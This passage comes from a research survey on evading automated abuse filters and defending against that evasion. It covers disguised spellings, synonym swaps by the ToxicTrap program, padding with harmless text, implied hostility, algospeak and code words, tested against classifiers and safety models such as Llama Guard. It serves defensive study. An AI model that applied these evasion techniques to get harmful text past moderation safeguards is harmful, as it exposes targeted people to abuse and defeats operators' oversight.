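|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
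| Missing Polish accents | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several changes at once | 0.343 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

Normalisation recovered about three quarters of the average loss, and about 70% of the loss caused by replacing letters with digits. The program deliberately does not restore missing accents, which had little effect on the classifier.

Górski and colleagues call this a "partly closed loop", because their program reverses changes that they had made themselves. Three of the six changes had also appeared in the classifier's training. The experiment therefore does not show how the program would handle a spelling its developers had not thought of, or what it would do to innocent messages, because all 520 requests were harmful. A program that restores letters where none had been replaced could garble a flat number or an order reference, and one that shortens every double letter would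 turn "good" into "god".

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) had earlier used normalisation to protect Perspective, in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They made 1,000 altered versions of each of 24 toxic comments. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the comments, and for 22 when the alterations were heavier. Their program searched each message for approximate matches to a list of toxic words and replaced them with the standard spelling. This brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments, or 20 with the heavier alterations. Processing took about twice as long.

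But the list came from the same 24 comments, so it contained exactly the words the program had to find. In use, the program would miss any abusive word not on the list. Approximate matching also makes the Scunthorpe problem worse, because more harmless words resemble a listed word than contain one exactly.

An ordinary spell checker needs no list of abusive words, but it doesn't always choose the right correction. Gröndahl and colleagues tried one on older classifiers whose F1 for hate speech had dropped because of typos. The spell checker raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.68 for one neural network trained on racist and sexist tweets, close to the original 0.76. It raised F1 only from 0.23 to 0.43 for the same kind of network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, compared with an original 0.69. Spell checkers can also change names, dialect words and new slang that the sender spelled as intended.

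An LLM could use the whole sentence to restore the text. In the Korean study, GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 53 on chrF when restoring neutral sentences with five examples in its prompt. Qwen2.5, a much smaller model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, scored 36, while native speakers scored 82. A poor restoration can introduce new errors before the message reaches the classifier.

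### Denoising from characters and context

To undo some disguises, a program has to consider the neighbouring words as well as the word itself. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which some people write in place of a swear word. A spell checker leaves it alone because the spelling is correct, while a rule that always replaced it would corrupt "the duck is swimming".

One repair is a small transformer that reads the characters of each word as well as its context. It was trained on a large collection of text in which 70% of the words were altered and another 10% hidden, and it had to predict the originals, which requires no abuse labels. The model passes its internal vectors to the classifier instead of a corrected message, and these vectors should be similar for a word and its misspellings.

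This model resisted altered spelling somewhat better than BERT. Its recall fell by 28% on the Wikipedia comments and 52% on the tweets, compared with 33% and 57% for BERT. Against padding with harmless words, it did worse than BERT on the Wikipedia comments and slightly better on the tweets. Averaging the two models' scores gave a recall of 73% on Wikipedia comments with both kinds of change, compared with about 60% for each model alone. The published F1 and recall imply that precision was about 50% for the combination and 59% for BERT alone, so some of the extra recall came from flagging more messages.

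The developer doesn't need to know which words a sender will disguise, but does need to choose which kinds of spelling change to train on. Kurita and colleagues used the same kinds in training and testing, so they did not measure how well the model handles new ones. On ordinary text, the model performed almost as well as BERT, with an F1 of 0.68 to BERT's 0.69 on the Wikipedia comments. They did not separately test harmless messages with unusual spelling. Context should help with these, since the model should be less likely to change "duck" to a swear word when the rest of the sentence is harmless.

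### Adversarial training

Instead of repairing the message, a developer can train the classifier on altered messages that keep their original labels. The usual mathematical objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here x is a message, y is its label, and θ is the set of the classifier's adjustable parameters. B(x) contains the original message and the altered versions that the developer wants the classifier to withstand. The function f gives a version's score, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training messages. The inner maximum selects the version on which the classifier does worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst losses.

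Suppose an abusive message scores 0.9 in its original spelling, and three altered versions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20. Ordinary training uses only the loss for the original spelling, 0.11, while adversarial training uses the largest loss, 1.20, and so concentrates on the version most likely to get past the classifier.

Finding the worst version takes a lot of computation, because an eight-word message with ten possible spellings for each word has 100 million versions. Developers therefore often add randomly altered copies to the training data, which in this example would give an average loss of about 0.51. Kurita et al. and Gröndahl et al. both call this simpler method adversarial training, although it does not search for the worst version.

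Even the simpler method raised BERT's recall in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, from 60% to 77% on the altered Wikipedia comments and from 34% to 45% on the altered tweets. But F1 on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 0.69 to 0.65. The published figures imply that precision fell from about 55% to 51%, so an operator would see more false alarms even when nobody was trying to evade the filter.

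Training on altered text helps more when the alterations are predictable. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled the training data of several older classifiers by adding altered copies. For one network, replacing letters with digits had cut F1 from 0.70 to 0.19, and training with the added copies raised it to 0.71. Typos had cut F1 to 0.40, and the training raised it to 0.66. The digit rule always altered a word in the same way, so the network could learn the new form, whereas random typos can turn a long word into many different strings.

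The Korean results show that adversarial training does not have to make a classifier worse on ordinary text. After training on obfuscated sentences, XLM-R's F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on obfuscated text and from 0.95 to 0.96 on ordinary text. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues obfuscated the neutral sentences as well as the toxic ones. If altered words appear mainly in abusive training messages, a classifier can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. It would then wrongly flag messages from people who make typos, write in dialect or are still learning the language. Altering harmless messages in the same way removes this association, although Lee and colleagues do not report a separate false positive rate.

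Adversarial training is much less effective against kinds of alteration that were not in the training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each of their nine kinds of alteration. Each copy did well on its own kind but worse on almost all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing. A classifier trained on repeated letters may therefore still miss a word with two letters swapped.

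### Encodings with a guarantee

A developer can test thousands of misspellings and still miss one that would change the decision. *Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a way to check every misspelling within a fixed limit, such as one typo per word. The system has two parts:

f(x) = g(α(x))

The encoding function α replaces the words of a message with codes, and the classifier g takes only the codes as input. The developer chooses α so that a word and its misspellings mostly get the same code. If "tomorrow" and "tomorow" share a code, g receives the same input for both. The encoding stays fixed while g trains as usual, so the developer can reuse it with BERT or any other classifier.

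Suppose a message has four words, each with 400 permitted misspellings, so it has 401⁴, or about 26 billion, possible versions. If the versions of each word map to at most two codes, the classifier can receive at most 2⁴, or 16, different inputs. A program can test all 16. If the classifier gets every one right, no permitted misspelling of the message can cause an error. The share of messages that pass this test is the robust accuracy.

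The guarantee covers misspellings that never appeared in training, which adversarial training can't offer. But it covers only changes within the limit. If the limit allows one typo per word and no added spaces, a sender can still try two typos or add a space. The guarantee also applies to a single message, so each new message needs its own check.

An encoding that resists typos also loses detail. "Threat" and "treat" differ by a single letter, so the encoding may have to give them the same code. The classifier must then tell "a treat for the children" from "a threat to the children" by the other words, which are little help here. Harmless misspellings benefit because they receive the same code as the correct spelling, but correctly spelled harmless words can become harder to distinguish from abusive ones. *Robust Encodings* presents a general method for classifying text, so an operator would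 have to measure this effect on abusive messages.

### Continual updating

Developers cannot anticipate every misspelling, so an operator may have to retrain the classifier as new kinds appear. Retraining can make the classifier worse at handling earlier kinds, because it alters the same parameters that store what the classifier learned about them.

Kang and colleagues trained BERT on their nine kinds of alteration one after another, in four different orders. When they simply continued training on each new kind, average accuracy fell from 84.2% after the first to 78.3% after all nine. In one example, a version of their system recognised a swear word written with look-alike characters, but no longer did so after training on words with inserted symbols.

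Their own system, ContiGuard, adds three things to reduce forgetting:

- An LLM writes down what the altered message probably means and any signs of toxicity, and the classifier uses these notes along with the message.
- The training strengthens internal features that help separate toxic from harmless messages and weakens those that do not.
- The system keeps a few examples of each earlier alteration, trains on them again, and keeps their vectors close to those from the previous version.

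ContiGuard's accuracy was 87.2% after the first kind and 86.5% after all nine. Removing the LLM's notes lowered the final figure the most, to 82.0%, while removing the stored examples lowered it to 84.7%.

Retraining an ordinary BERT on all the data collected so far is a simpler way to avoid most of the forgetting, and it gave a final accuracy of 85.9%, almost as high as ContiGuard's. The operator has to keep the old messages and repeat more of the training each time, but fine-tuning a model of this size takes little compute. ContiGuard normally needs an LLM to analyse every message, which adds cost and delay. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that uses the LLM only in training and checks about 220 messages a second. They report that this version still did well on misspellings collected from real users.

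Kang and colleagues trained ContiGuard on each of the nine kinds of alteration before measuring its accuracy on that kind. They did not test it on any kind missing from its training. The harmless comments in the test also had altered spelling, which makes the accuracy more informative, but Kang and colleagues report no separate false positive rate. If errors were equally common among abusive and harmless comments, ContiGuard would flag about one in seven harmless comments with altered spelling.

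Each update also needs labelled examples. The main experiment used 2,584 for each kind of alteration, but the system still performed well with a fifth of that number, and training then took about nine minutes per kind. An operator would probably take much longer to notice that senders had adopted a new spelling and to find about 500 examples to label, and messages using it could keep getting through in the meantime.

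## Experiments with reworded messages

Unlike a misspelled word, a reworded insult has no standard form to restore. Changing "knucklehead" to "idiot" would help only if the developer had anticipated that substitution, and nobody can list every way of calling someone stupid.

Researchers have tested three ways of rewording a message such as "You're an idiot". The sender can replace the word that a filter would flag ("You're a knucklehead"), add harmless text ("You're an idiot. Lovely weather, though"), or only imply the insult ("Some village is missing you"). Classifiers miss many messages of all three kinds, but the published miss rates need careful interpretation because rewording a message can also change whether it is abusive.

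### Replacing the flagged word

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a program developed at Amazon to automate word replacement. ToxicTrap started with messages that a classifier had correctly flagged and altered them until the classifier labelled them harmless or the program ran out of permitted changes. It could alter only a few words, and the sentence had to stay close to its original meaning.

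ToxicTrap was tested on three transformer classifiers. Two were trained on comments released by Jigsaw. One of these decided only whether a comment was toxic, while the other assigned separate labels such as "threat" and "insult". The third classifier sorted Davidson and colleagues' tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. Of the messages each classifier had flagged, ToxicTrap got 98.75% past the multi-label classifier, 99% past the single-label one and 72% past the tweet classifier. The multi-label classifier had caught only about 65% of the toxic comments before the changes, so it would have caught fewer than one in 100 after them.

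These figures are for synonyms combined with small spelling changes. With synonyms alone, between 84% and 98% of the comments got past the multi-label classifier, depending on the source of the synonyms. For the tweets, the range was 34% to 70%.

A human sender would probably be worse at evading the classifier than ToxicTrap, which received the classifier's score after every attempt and made about 50 attempts per message. A person usually learns only that their message was blocked, and a service can detect 50 near-copies from one account.

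Adversarial training reduced ToxicTrap's success rate from 99% to 72% against the multi-label classifier and from 99% to 60% against the single-verdict one. The tweet classifier improved far more, letting through 6% of ToxicTrap's versions, down from 72%, after training on messages altered by five other programs. That training included no ToxicTrap messages, but the other programs also swapped synonyms and altered spellings, so the classifier had trained on similar kinds of changes. The training also lowered average recall across the three classes on ordinary tweets from 71% to 64%.

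### When the altered message is no longer abusive

The main objection to such experiments is that the classifier may be right to pass the altered message. One program turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots running Seattle" into praise for "capable geeks". The experiment counts this as a successful evasion, although no abuse remains. Such mistakes are to be expected, since removing the abuse is often the easiest way to lower a message's abuse score. Some programs also use a BERT-type model to choose replacements that fit the surrounding words, and "capable" fits where "incompetent" was.

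Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, measured the problem and tried to correct it. They collected 936,742 altered messages from 25 methods, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap. Removing duplicates left 475,248, and filters for bad grammar and unnatural wording reduced that to 401,782. They then used two language models to check whether each message was still toxic, and kept the 264,672 that both classified as toxic.

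Annotators checked 200 messages from each stage. They judged 89% of the unfiltered messages toxic and 80% natural, compared with 94% and 86% at the final stage. The objection therefore applies to about one in nine unfiltered messages, which is a serious flaw in a test set but explains only a small part of ToxicTrap's success. If one in nine of its successes against the multi-label classifier was spurious, it still got about 87% of the flagged comments through.

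The last filter removed about 137,000 messages, around three quarters of them toxic, judging by the annotators' percentages. It discarded any message whose toxicity either model failed to recognise, so the remaining messages are probably easier for models in general to classify. TaeBench may therefore understate how often abuse filters miss reworded messages.

The rewording method also affects how often the abuse survives. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of hateful text written by LLMs and altered to evade detection. They read ten altered messages for each method they checked. For most methods, 7 to 10 of the ten were as hateful as before. Full paraphrases preserved the abuse least often. Of ten that got past Perspective, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful, possibly because the model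 that wrote them had been trained to avoid harmful text.

### Trying the same messages on other filters

Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn similar cues, so a message altered to evade one may also evade another. Zhu and colleagues used TaeBench to test Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard (Meta's model for checking conversations with chatbots) and NeMo Guardrails (a toolkit, run here with GPT-3.5). All four have since been updated or superseded. The table shows the percentage of toxic messages each one missed.

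| Filter | Comments, original | Comments, altered | Tweets, original | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| OpenAI moderation | 24 | 22 | 25 | 36 |
| Llama Guard | 44 | 77 | 27 | 67 |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 9 | not reported | 7 |

OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer of the altered comments than of the originals. This comparison probably understates the damage because the two sets are not matched pairs. Every altered comment began as one that another classifier had caught, so the altered set started from easier material. NeMo Guardrails missed the least, but when harmless messages were altered to look toxic to a classifier, it wrongly flagged 60% of the comments and half of the tweets.

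Becker and colleagues compared a 2024 version of OpenAI's service with the one it replaced, using 120 hateful messages written by LLMs. Most methods succeeded about five percentage points less often against the newer version. The largest drop, 13 points, was for word replacement that left the names of groups unchanged. Even the least successful method, which changes only spelling, got 71% of the messages through, and Becker and colleagues judged about 80% of a small sample of those to be as hateful as the originals. They also found that the earlier study had slightly exaggerated the danger. Six of its 120 messages already counted as harmless before being altered, and success rates were about six points lower on a fresh random sample.

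TaeBench is also useful as training data. A small version of BERT trained only on ordinary comments missed 75% of the altered toxic ones. Adding TaeBench examples to its training cut this to 15%, while adding the same number of unfiltered examples cut it to 17%. For Detoxify, filtered and unfiltered examples both cut misses from 54% to 23%. Checking that altered messages are still abusive seems to matter more for testing a classifier than for training one.

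Both classifiers' false positive rates on altered harmless messages rose, from 56% to 75% for the small BERT and from 2% to 23% for Detoxify. When Zhu and colleagues also trained them on many altered harmless messages, the rates fell to 53% and 4%, and the classifiers still missed only 16% and 23% of the toxic ones. Altering harmless sentences as well as toxic ones had also worked well against Korean misspellings. The Detoxify figures are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a test on only 126 harmless messages.

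### Harmless text around the abuse

Adding harmless text exploits the way a classifier weighs evidence. Suppose an insult raises the total z to 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90, and each friendly word lowers z by 0.6. After six friendly words, z is −1.4 and the score is 0.20. This weighing suits many tasks, such as rating film reviews, where a review with one complaint and six compliments is favourable. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that abuse is not symmetrical in this way, because adding hate to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but adding pleasantries to a hateful message does not necessarily make it acceptable.

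In one study, researchers padded hateful messages with common English words and tested several classifiers that predate transformers. For one network trained on racist and sexist tweets, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and training on padded messages restored it to 0.68. F1 for a classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, so ordinary words were weak evidence that a message was non-hateful.

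Transformers have the same weakness, though not all to the same degree. In *No offence, Bert -- I insult only humans!* (2023), adding a few positive words changed the classification given by almost every toxicity model tested. The paper also reports that one RoBERTa classifier needed more than twice as much padding as the others, and that another model still rated the text strongly toxic at the maximum length. Padding had lowered BERT's recall by only three points in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their added words were neutral.

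An operator can counter padding by scoring each sentence separately and acting on the highest score. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) provide some evidence about the trade-off between recall and false alarms in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three small LLMs numbered lists of harmful and harmless sentences, 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which were harmful. Recall fell as they added harmless sentences and was higher when the models judged one sentence at a time. But judging sentences alone produced many false alarms. On a dataset where 38% of the sentences were hateful, mostly by implication, Llama 3 caught 89% of the hateful ones but flagged 71% of all sentences, so only 48% of the sentences it flagged were hateful.

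Splitting a text also makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless sentence has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless message of ten sentences has about a 40% chance of at least one. A service that limits messages to a sentence or so mostly avoids this problem, because senders have little room for padding.

### Hostility put as a reasoned argument

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested whether filters recognise hostility that contains no insults. They began with about 266,000 posts from six hate speech datasets and kept 16,426 that at least eight of eleven detectors flagged. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, identified the hostile conclusion of each post and produced two statements to support it, a widely shared value and a claim about the group. The test message contains only these two statements. "Catholics make bad neighbours, don't rent to them" might become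 "A landlord has to think of the other tenants. Complaints went up when Catholic families moved in."

After annotators checked the set, it contained 4,745 such arguments. DeepSeek then wrote two subtler versions of each. One refers to the group indirectly, and the other is a casual post with disclaimers and hints. Su and colleagues tested twelve models, including three encoders (BERT-type transformers that output a score) and three safety models (LLMs trained specifically to check content). The table shows the average percentage of messages that each type of model flagged.

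| Type of model | Original post | Reasoned argument | Group named indirectly | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Four smaller open LLMs | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Safety models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Every type of model did much worse on the reasoned arguments, but the way Su and colleagues chose the messages exaggerates the drop. They used at least five of the tested models to help select the original posts, which raises those models' scores on the posts. They also used two other BERT-type classifiers to remove arguments that looked openly hateful, which makes low scores more likely for similar classifiers.

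One of the three encoders, Caselli and colleagues' HateBERT, was also probably not ready for use, because Su and colleagues ran it as downloaded, without the fine-tuning it needs. It flagged 25% of the original posts and none of the arguments. The other two encoders flagged an average of 73% of the posts and 25% of the arguments, which is still a steep fall.

People did not always see the hostility either. In a sample of 500 cases, at least two of the three annotators could infer a hostile view from 85% of the reasoned arguments, 76% of the messages that named the group indirectly and 64% of those with disclaimers. A model that agreed perfectly with these annotators would therefore score 64% on the messages with disclaimers (the last column). GPT-5 mini, the best model on these messages, scored 50%, which is 14 points below the annotators rather than 50 points below a perfect score.

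The main test contained no harmless messages, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Su and colleagues also ran a smaller test that added arguments for friendly conclusions, for example that a community should welcome the group. GPT-5 mini classified 73% of the messages in this mixed set correctly, DeepSeek 62% and the open model gpt-oss-20b 55%. All three had scored above 92% on HateCheck. Human majority verdicts were more accurate than the models, matching the intended label 86% of the time.

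To find the cause, Su and colleagues then gave three small LLMs the unstated step in each argument, for example that the group harms the community. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the messages with disclaimers rose from 23% to 92%. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to infer the missing step. The result fits that explanation, but the added step is itself openly hostile, so a model could flag it without connecting it to the rest of the message.

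Making a model more sensitive can also make it flag harmless messages. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged many harmless statements just because they mentioned sensitive groups or topics, though GPT-3.5 did not. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, say that LLMs both flag innocent remarks about vulnerable groups and miss real hostility. They address this by showing the model labelled examples that are about similar groups or close in meaning to the new message.

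### A missed message or a different policy

Su and colleagues call their arguments "policy-compliant", meaning that they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats but still support a discriminatory conclusion. If an operator bans only slurs and threats, its filter is right to pass these arguments. A low detection rate would then mostly show that researchers want a stricter rule than the operator has chosen. This defence of the filter is strongest for political opinion. The same sentence claiming that new arrivals have strained a town's schools can be a pretext for hostility or a sincere concern. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the reasoned arguments against gay people but only 20% of those against elites, a group that few hate speech policies protect.

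The opposing view is based on the effect on the people targeted. Hartmann and colleagues call hate speech a contested concept, but they cite research finding that its subtle forms can do as much damage as explicit ones. Many operators' rules also cover more than vocabulary. The streaming service Twitch says in its guidelines that context matters, yet *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that its automatic filter, AutoMod, relied heavily on slurs and easily let implicit hate through. By Twitch's own standard, those misses are detection failures.

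Both views can be right about different messages. To find out which applies, an operator can ask reviewers to judge a sample of messages the filter allowed against its written policy. The filter has failed if reviewers agree that a message breaks the rules, but if they can't agree, the operator needs to clarify the rules before retraining the model. SoftHateBench's annotators judged whether they could infer a hostile view, so their answers can't be used to decide what a particular service should block.

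This dispute is less likely to arise over polite threats, because hardly any operator would knowingly let a stranger frighten a parent by writing "I know which school your daughter goes to". SoftHateBench covers only hostility towards groups, and TaeBench does not report threats separately, so neither gives a miss rate for such messages. Better reasoning about the text would only partly help to detect them, because another parent offering a lift could send the same sentence.

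## How people disguise what they write, and the cost to readability

Researchers' programs produced most of the altered messages in the experiments so far. People who disguise their own messages have different habits, and they need the recipient to understand the message, because a threat can't frighten someone who can't read it.

### Misspellings that people wrote

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected real spellings from more than 18 million sentences in nine datasets. They chose these datasets because offensive text was likely to contain disguised words. Their program gave each word a code for its sound, much as an older method gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. It then grouped words that sounded alike and differed by only a few characters, which produced more than 600,000 variants.

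Many of these variants would be hard to predict from a fixed rule. People hyphenate words ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters, or capitalise part of a word to add a second insult, as in "democRATs". Not all of these changes are attempts at evasion. Someone who writes "democRATs" wants readers to notice the change, and other variants are probably typing errors.

Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the spellings that three earlier programs generate. They ran the programs on five common offensive words and counted the spellings that at least 50 people had used on Reddit. These included 126 of TextBugger's 244 spellings (52%), but only one of the 62 from the other two programs. In a larger check with about 3,000 offensive words and 34 million news comments, 7% of TextBugger's spellings appeared at least once, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the others'. A filter that fails on generated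 misspellings may therefore be failing on text that few people would write.

But the disguised spellings people really use are no easier for a classifier to catch. When a program chose the most damaging human spellings for each message, it got 71% to 82% of harmful messages past BERT and 78% to 93% past RoBERTa, depending on the dataset. Simple normalisation also helped less against them. Removing accents from letters cut one older program's success against RoBERTa from almost 100% to between 5% and 17%, but human spellings still succeeded at least 77% of the time.

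To build the *NoisyHate* test set, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) took existing toxic comments and replaced one word in each with a spelling that real users had written. Crowd workers checked the results, and 1,339 comments remained. According to the first version of *NoisyHate* (2023), spelling correctors restored 58% to 76% of the altered words. The human spellings could mislead BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective as they stood in 2023.

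A sender can alter more than one word. If a corrector restored each altered word 76% of the time, independently of the others, it would fully repair only 44% of messages with three altered words. The test set also can't be used to measure how often real disguises confuse readers, because the crowd workers' check removed poor examples.

### Eleven methods in 121 messages

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied how people alter whole messages, using a random sample of 2,000 in English and Chinese. The messages came from Davidson and colleagues' tweets, British text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and a collection of abusive and sexual Chinese sentences. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic, which here includes spam, and whether the sender had altered it on purpose to get past a filter. By majority vote, 1,476 messages were toxic, and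 121 of those (8%) were deliberately altered. Wang and colleagues sorted the alterations into eleven methods.

| Method | Share of the 121 messages |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with one that sounds similar | 36% |
| Abbreviating | 16% |
| Switching to another language or script | 15% |
| Inserting extra characters | 13% |
| Using look-alike characters | 12% |
| Masking a letter with a symbol | 7% |
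| Splitting a word with a space | 7% |
| Splitting a character into parts that resemble it | 5% |
| Swapping letters | 4% |
| Surrounding the message with harmless text | 2% |
| Merging neighbouring characters into one that resembles them | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some messages combined methods. The three most common methods usually change a whole word, which makes them harder to reverse than a stray symbol. Swapped letters, which are standard in experiments with generated misspellings, appeared in only about five messages.

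The 8% figure is not a good estimate for any particular service. It may be too high, because people write "nite" for "night" to save time or space, and an annotator could mistake this for evasion. It may also be too low, because Davidson and colleagues' keyword search would have missed any tweet whose sender had disguised every listed term it contained. Wang and colleagues also give no separate figure for abuse, and advertisers who send spam in bulk may have more reason to evade filters than someone insulting an acquaintance.

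### Algospeak

"Algospeak" is language that users change to avoid automated moderation. A well-known example is "unalive", which replaces "kill" or "suicide". In June 2022, researchers gathered 70 examples from news articles and social media posts, used them to find TikTok creators who wrote this way, and interviewed 19 of them.

Most of these creators were discussing sensitive subjects, not abusing anyone. Their videos covered sex education, race, sexual assault and gay and lesbian life, as well as comedy and books. They believed that TikTok's software reacted to single words and ignored context. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok removed a video for bullying because it contained the word "harassment", but left the video up when the word was partly masked.

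The creators also thought that the software had learned to catch familiar respellings, so they moved on to entirely new words, emoji or gestures. They inferred this from which videos disappeared, and had no direct knowledge of how TikTok's system worked. The researchers excluded videos showing violence or extremism when they looked for people to interview, so the interviews can't establish what share of algospeak is abusive. But an operator that treated "unalive" as a sign of a threat would flag some people who were trying to prevent suicide.

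News organisations use algospeak too. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* quotes Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, who says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team mainly alters words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group. Deutsche Welle works in 32 languages, so it needs alterations that a broad audience can read, even though they may be easier for a filter to reverse.

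In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) used AI to find altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 film summaries by Chinese video makers. The summaries came from 96 YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators with advertisements embedded in their videos altered fewer words overall, but more on a few topics that had drawn explicit warnings. Zhao argues that creators adopt these changes collectively, in response to the moderation they expect, and that this reinforces restrictive norms. A disguised word may therefore indicate only that the writer expects a filter to flag it.

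*Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes how TikTok users' algospeak combines altered words with other media. A filter that checks only the caption will miss part of the message.

### The trade-off between detection and understanding

Deutsche Welle's choice reflects a trade-off that Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe mathematically. The more a sender alters a message, the less likely a filter is to detect it, but the less likely readers are to understand it. They model the fall in understanding with a logistic curve, a falling version of the sigmoid function that classifiers use to produce scores:

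U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, roughly the number of altered words in their experiment. U is the share of readers who recover the meaning, α sets how steeply that share falls, and β is the value of d at which half of the readers still understand.

Detection, D, follows a curve of the same form with its own steepness and midpoint. A sender who wants readers to understand a message that the filter misses would choose the amount of alteration that maximises:

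U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Evasion is easiest when the midpoint for understanding is at a higher level of disguise than the midpoint for detection. At levels between the two, the filter misses most messages, but most readers can still understand them.

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o had correctly identified all of them as misinformation and selected the words that mattered most to its classification. A researcher altered these words in seven ways, each at five levels from about 10% to about 50% of the statement, which produced 700 altered statements.

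Seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each statement contained misinformation. As a separate task, they tried to restore the altered words, which measured their understanding. The table shows the midpoints for GPT-4o mini, measured in altered words.

| Alteration | Midpoint for detection | Midpoint for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | above 5 | above 5 |
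| Spelling by sound | above 5 | above 5 |
| Misspelling that forms another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Ordinary misspelling did little to hide the statements. Even at the highest level of misspelling, GPT-4o mini caught more than 80% of them. Code words worked much better, and about 2.7 of them were enough to get half of the statements through. But code words also obscured the meaning, and with just one, the model recovered the original only 40% of the time.

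GPT-4o mini stopped understanding statements with code words well before it stopped detecting them. The fitted curve implies it would still detect about 93% of statements with one code word. If 40% of readers understood such a statement, the chance of it both passing and being understood would be 0.40 × 0.07, or about 3%. More code words would get more statements through, but fewer readers would follow them. Code words would be nearly useless if human readers were like GPT-4o mini, but TikTok creators rely on them, so their audiences probably know the codes.

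The general pattern is more reliable than the exact midpoints. Across the seven models and seven kinds of alteration, detection fell significantly in 42 of 49 combinations and understanding in 33. But each curve is based on only six levels of alteration, including no alteration. The paper also gives two different midpoints for GPT-4o mini's detection of code words, 2.7 and 3.7. The lower one fits better with the paper's report that four code words got 80% of statements through, since it predicts 87% and the higher one predicts 61%. For understanding, two unrelated models have identical midpoints for five of the seven kinds of alteration, which suggests an error in the analysis.

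### Models in place of readers

The experiment had no human readers, and Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are still necessary. People may understand much more than the models did. In the Korean misspelling experiment, native speakers restored disguised sentences far more accurately than GPT-4.1.

Restoring the original word is also a stricter test than understanding the message. Fillies and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. A reader can understand "the medic lied to you" without guessing that the original said "doctor". The low midpoint for paraphrases may therefore reflect the scoring more than any difficulty readers had understanding the message.

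The subject matter also limits how far the results apply to abuse. To recognise misinformation, a model has to identify a statement's claim and compare it with the facts, so hiding the word "vaccine" may remove the claim. A threat such as "I'll be waiting outside your [code word] tonight", by contrast, is menacing whatever the code word means. But a short insult such as "You're an idiot" depends almost entirely on one word, so a single substitution could hide it. A threshold of 2.7 words in a statement of 10 to 15 words therefore can't be applied to abusive messages of three or four words.

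All 700 statements were false, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models flag true statements altered in the same way. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes flag a message because it looks strange, without recovering its meaning. If so, it could also flag harmless algospeak.

### What the sender and recipient share

Fillies and colleagues stress that the midpoint for understanding depends on common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark defines this in *Common Ground*, from his 1996 book *Using Language*, as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold jointly. A group that has used a code for months can follow messages that would baffle a newcomer. In the formula, more common ground means a higher β.

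It seems to follow that a sender who knows the recipient can disguise a message more heavily than one who addresses the public. This is an inference from the model, which Fillies and colleagues did not test on pairs of people. Suppose a message has three altered words and the filter has a 39% chance of catching it. Let α be 1.5, and let β be 1 for the public and 4 for a former partner. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the audience could matter:

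| Reader | Chance of understanding | Chance that the message passes and the reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 5% | 3% |
| Former partner | 82% | 50% |

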